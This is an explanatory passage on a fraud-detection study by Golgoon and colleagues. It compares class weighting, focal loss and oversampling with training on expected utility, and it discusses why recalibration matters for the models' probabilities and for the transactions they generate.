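Models trained with class weights, focal loss or oversampling had AUPRC at least as high as models trained the standard way, so they ranked payments at least as well. All three methods still did worse than blocking nothing, because the models blocked between 14 and 280 times as many payments as were fraudulent.

Although the remedies have different names, all three rows involve a form of class weighting. The version with focal loss also gave each fraud a weight of about 900, and "oversampling" meant reweighting the classes within each batch instead of copying records.

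Combining these weights with the 5% threshold counts the high cost of a missed fraud twice, once in training and again in the decision rule. The threshold also depends on accurate probabilities, which the weights distort. If training multiplies the odds by 900, a score of 5% corresponds to a true probability of about 0.006%.

Training on expected utility puts the costs into the training objective in a different way. For each payment, the model's probability p acts as the probability of blocking it:

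expected utility = (value of allowing it) + p × (gain from blocking it)

For the largest payments, blocking a fraud gains 1.98 over letting it through, and blocking an honest payment loses 0.102. A large fraud therefore counts about 19 times as much as an honest payment of the same size, far less than 900 times.

This objective would push every probability towards 0 or 1, so the researchers added a penalty for moving far from the original model's predictions. They also kept some of the ordinary next-token training. Utility rose from 1.17 to 1.26 and improved in all ten repetitions. The gain was worth about $12 per 1,000 payments.

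The penalty doesn't explain the gain. Adding it to class weights raised utility only from −0.76 to −0.34. In three repetitions, training on expected utility without the penalty still gave 1.28, compared with 1.24 for standard training.

### Could recalibration have rescued the failed versions?

Golgoon and colleagues recalibrated only the standard model, which raised its utility from 1.17 to at most 1.20. Training on expected utility did better because it improved the ranking, which recalibration can't do. But they didn't recalibrate the versions trained with class weights, focal loss or oversampling, whose probabilities were much more poorly calibrated.

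Recalibration would very probably have fixed them, because they ranked cases well and most of the damage came from exaggerated probabilities that led to too many blocks. Even a simple search for the best threshold on validation data should have brought their utility to about 0.19 or more, since the search could always choose a threshold high enough that the model blocked nothing. After proper recalibration, the versions with class weights and focal loss might have roughly matched the standard model, and the oversampled version, with an AUPRC of 0.724, might have beaten it.

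This isn't certain, because AUPRC doesn't account for payment size. A model can find more frauds but miss the expensive ones, and training on expected utility gives most weight to those. The experiment therefore shows that combining class weights with a cost-based threshold is harmful without recalibration, but not that training on expected utility is better than class weights followed by recalibration.

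Class weights, focal loss and oversampling also distorted the transactions the models generated, which recalibrating the scores would not fix. When the researchers had each model generate future transactions for real customers, the version trained on expected utility produced frauds at 0.9 times the real rate, while the versions trained with the other methods produced between 9 and 136 times too many. A bank that also wanted to simulate customers with one of those versions would have to retrain it.
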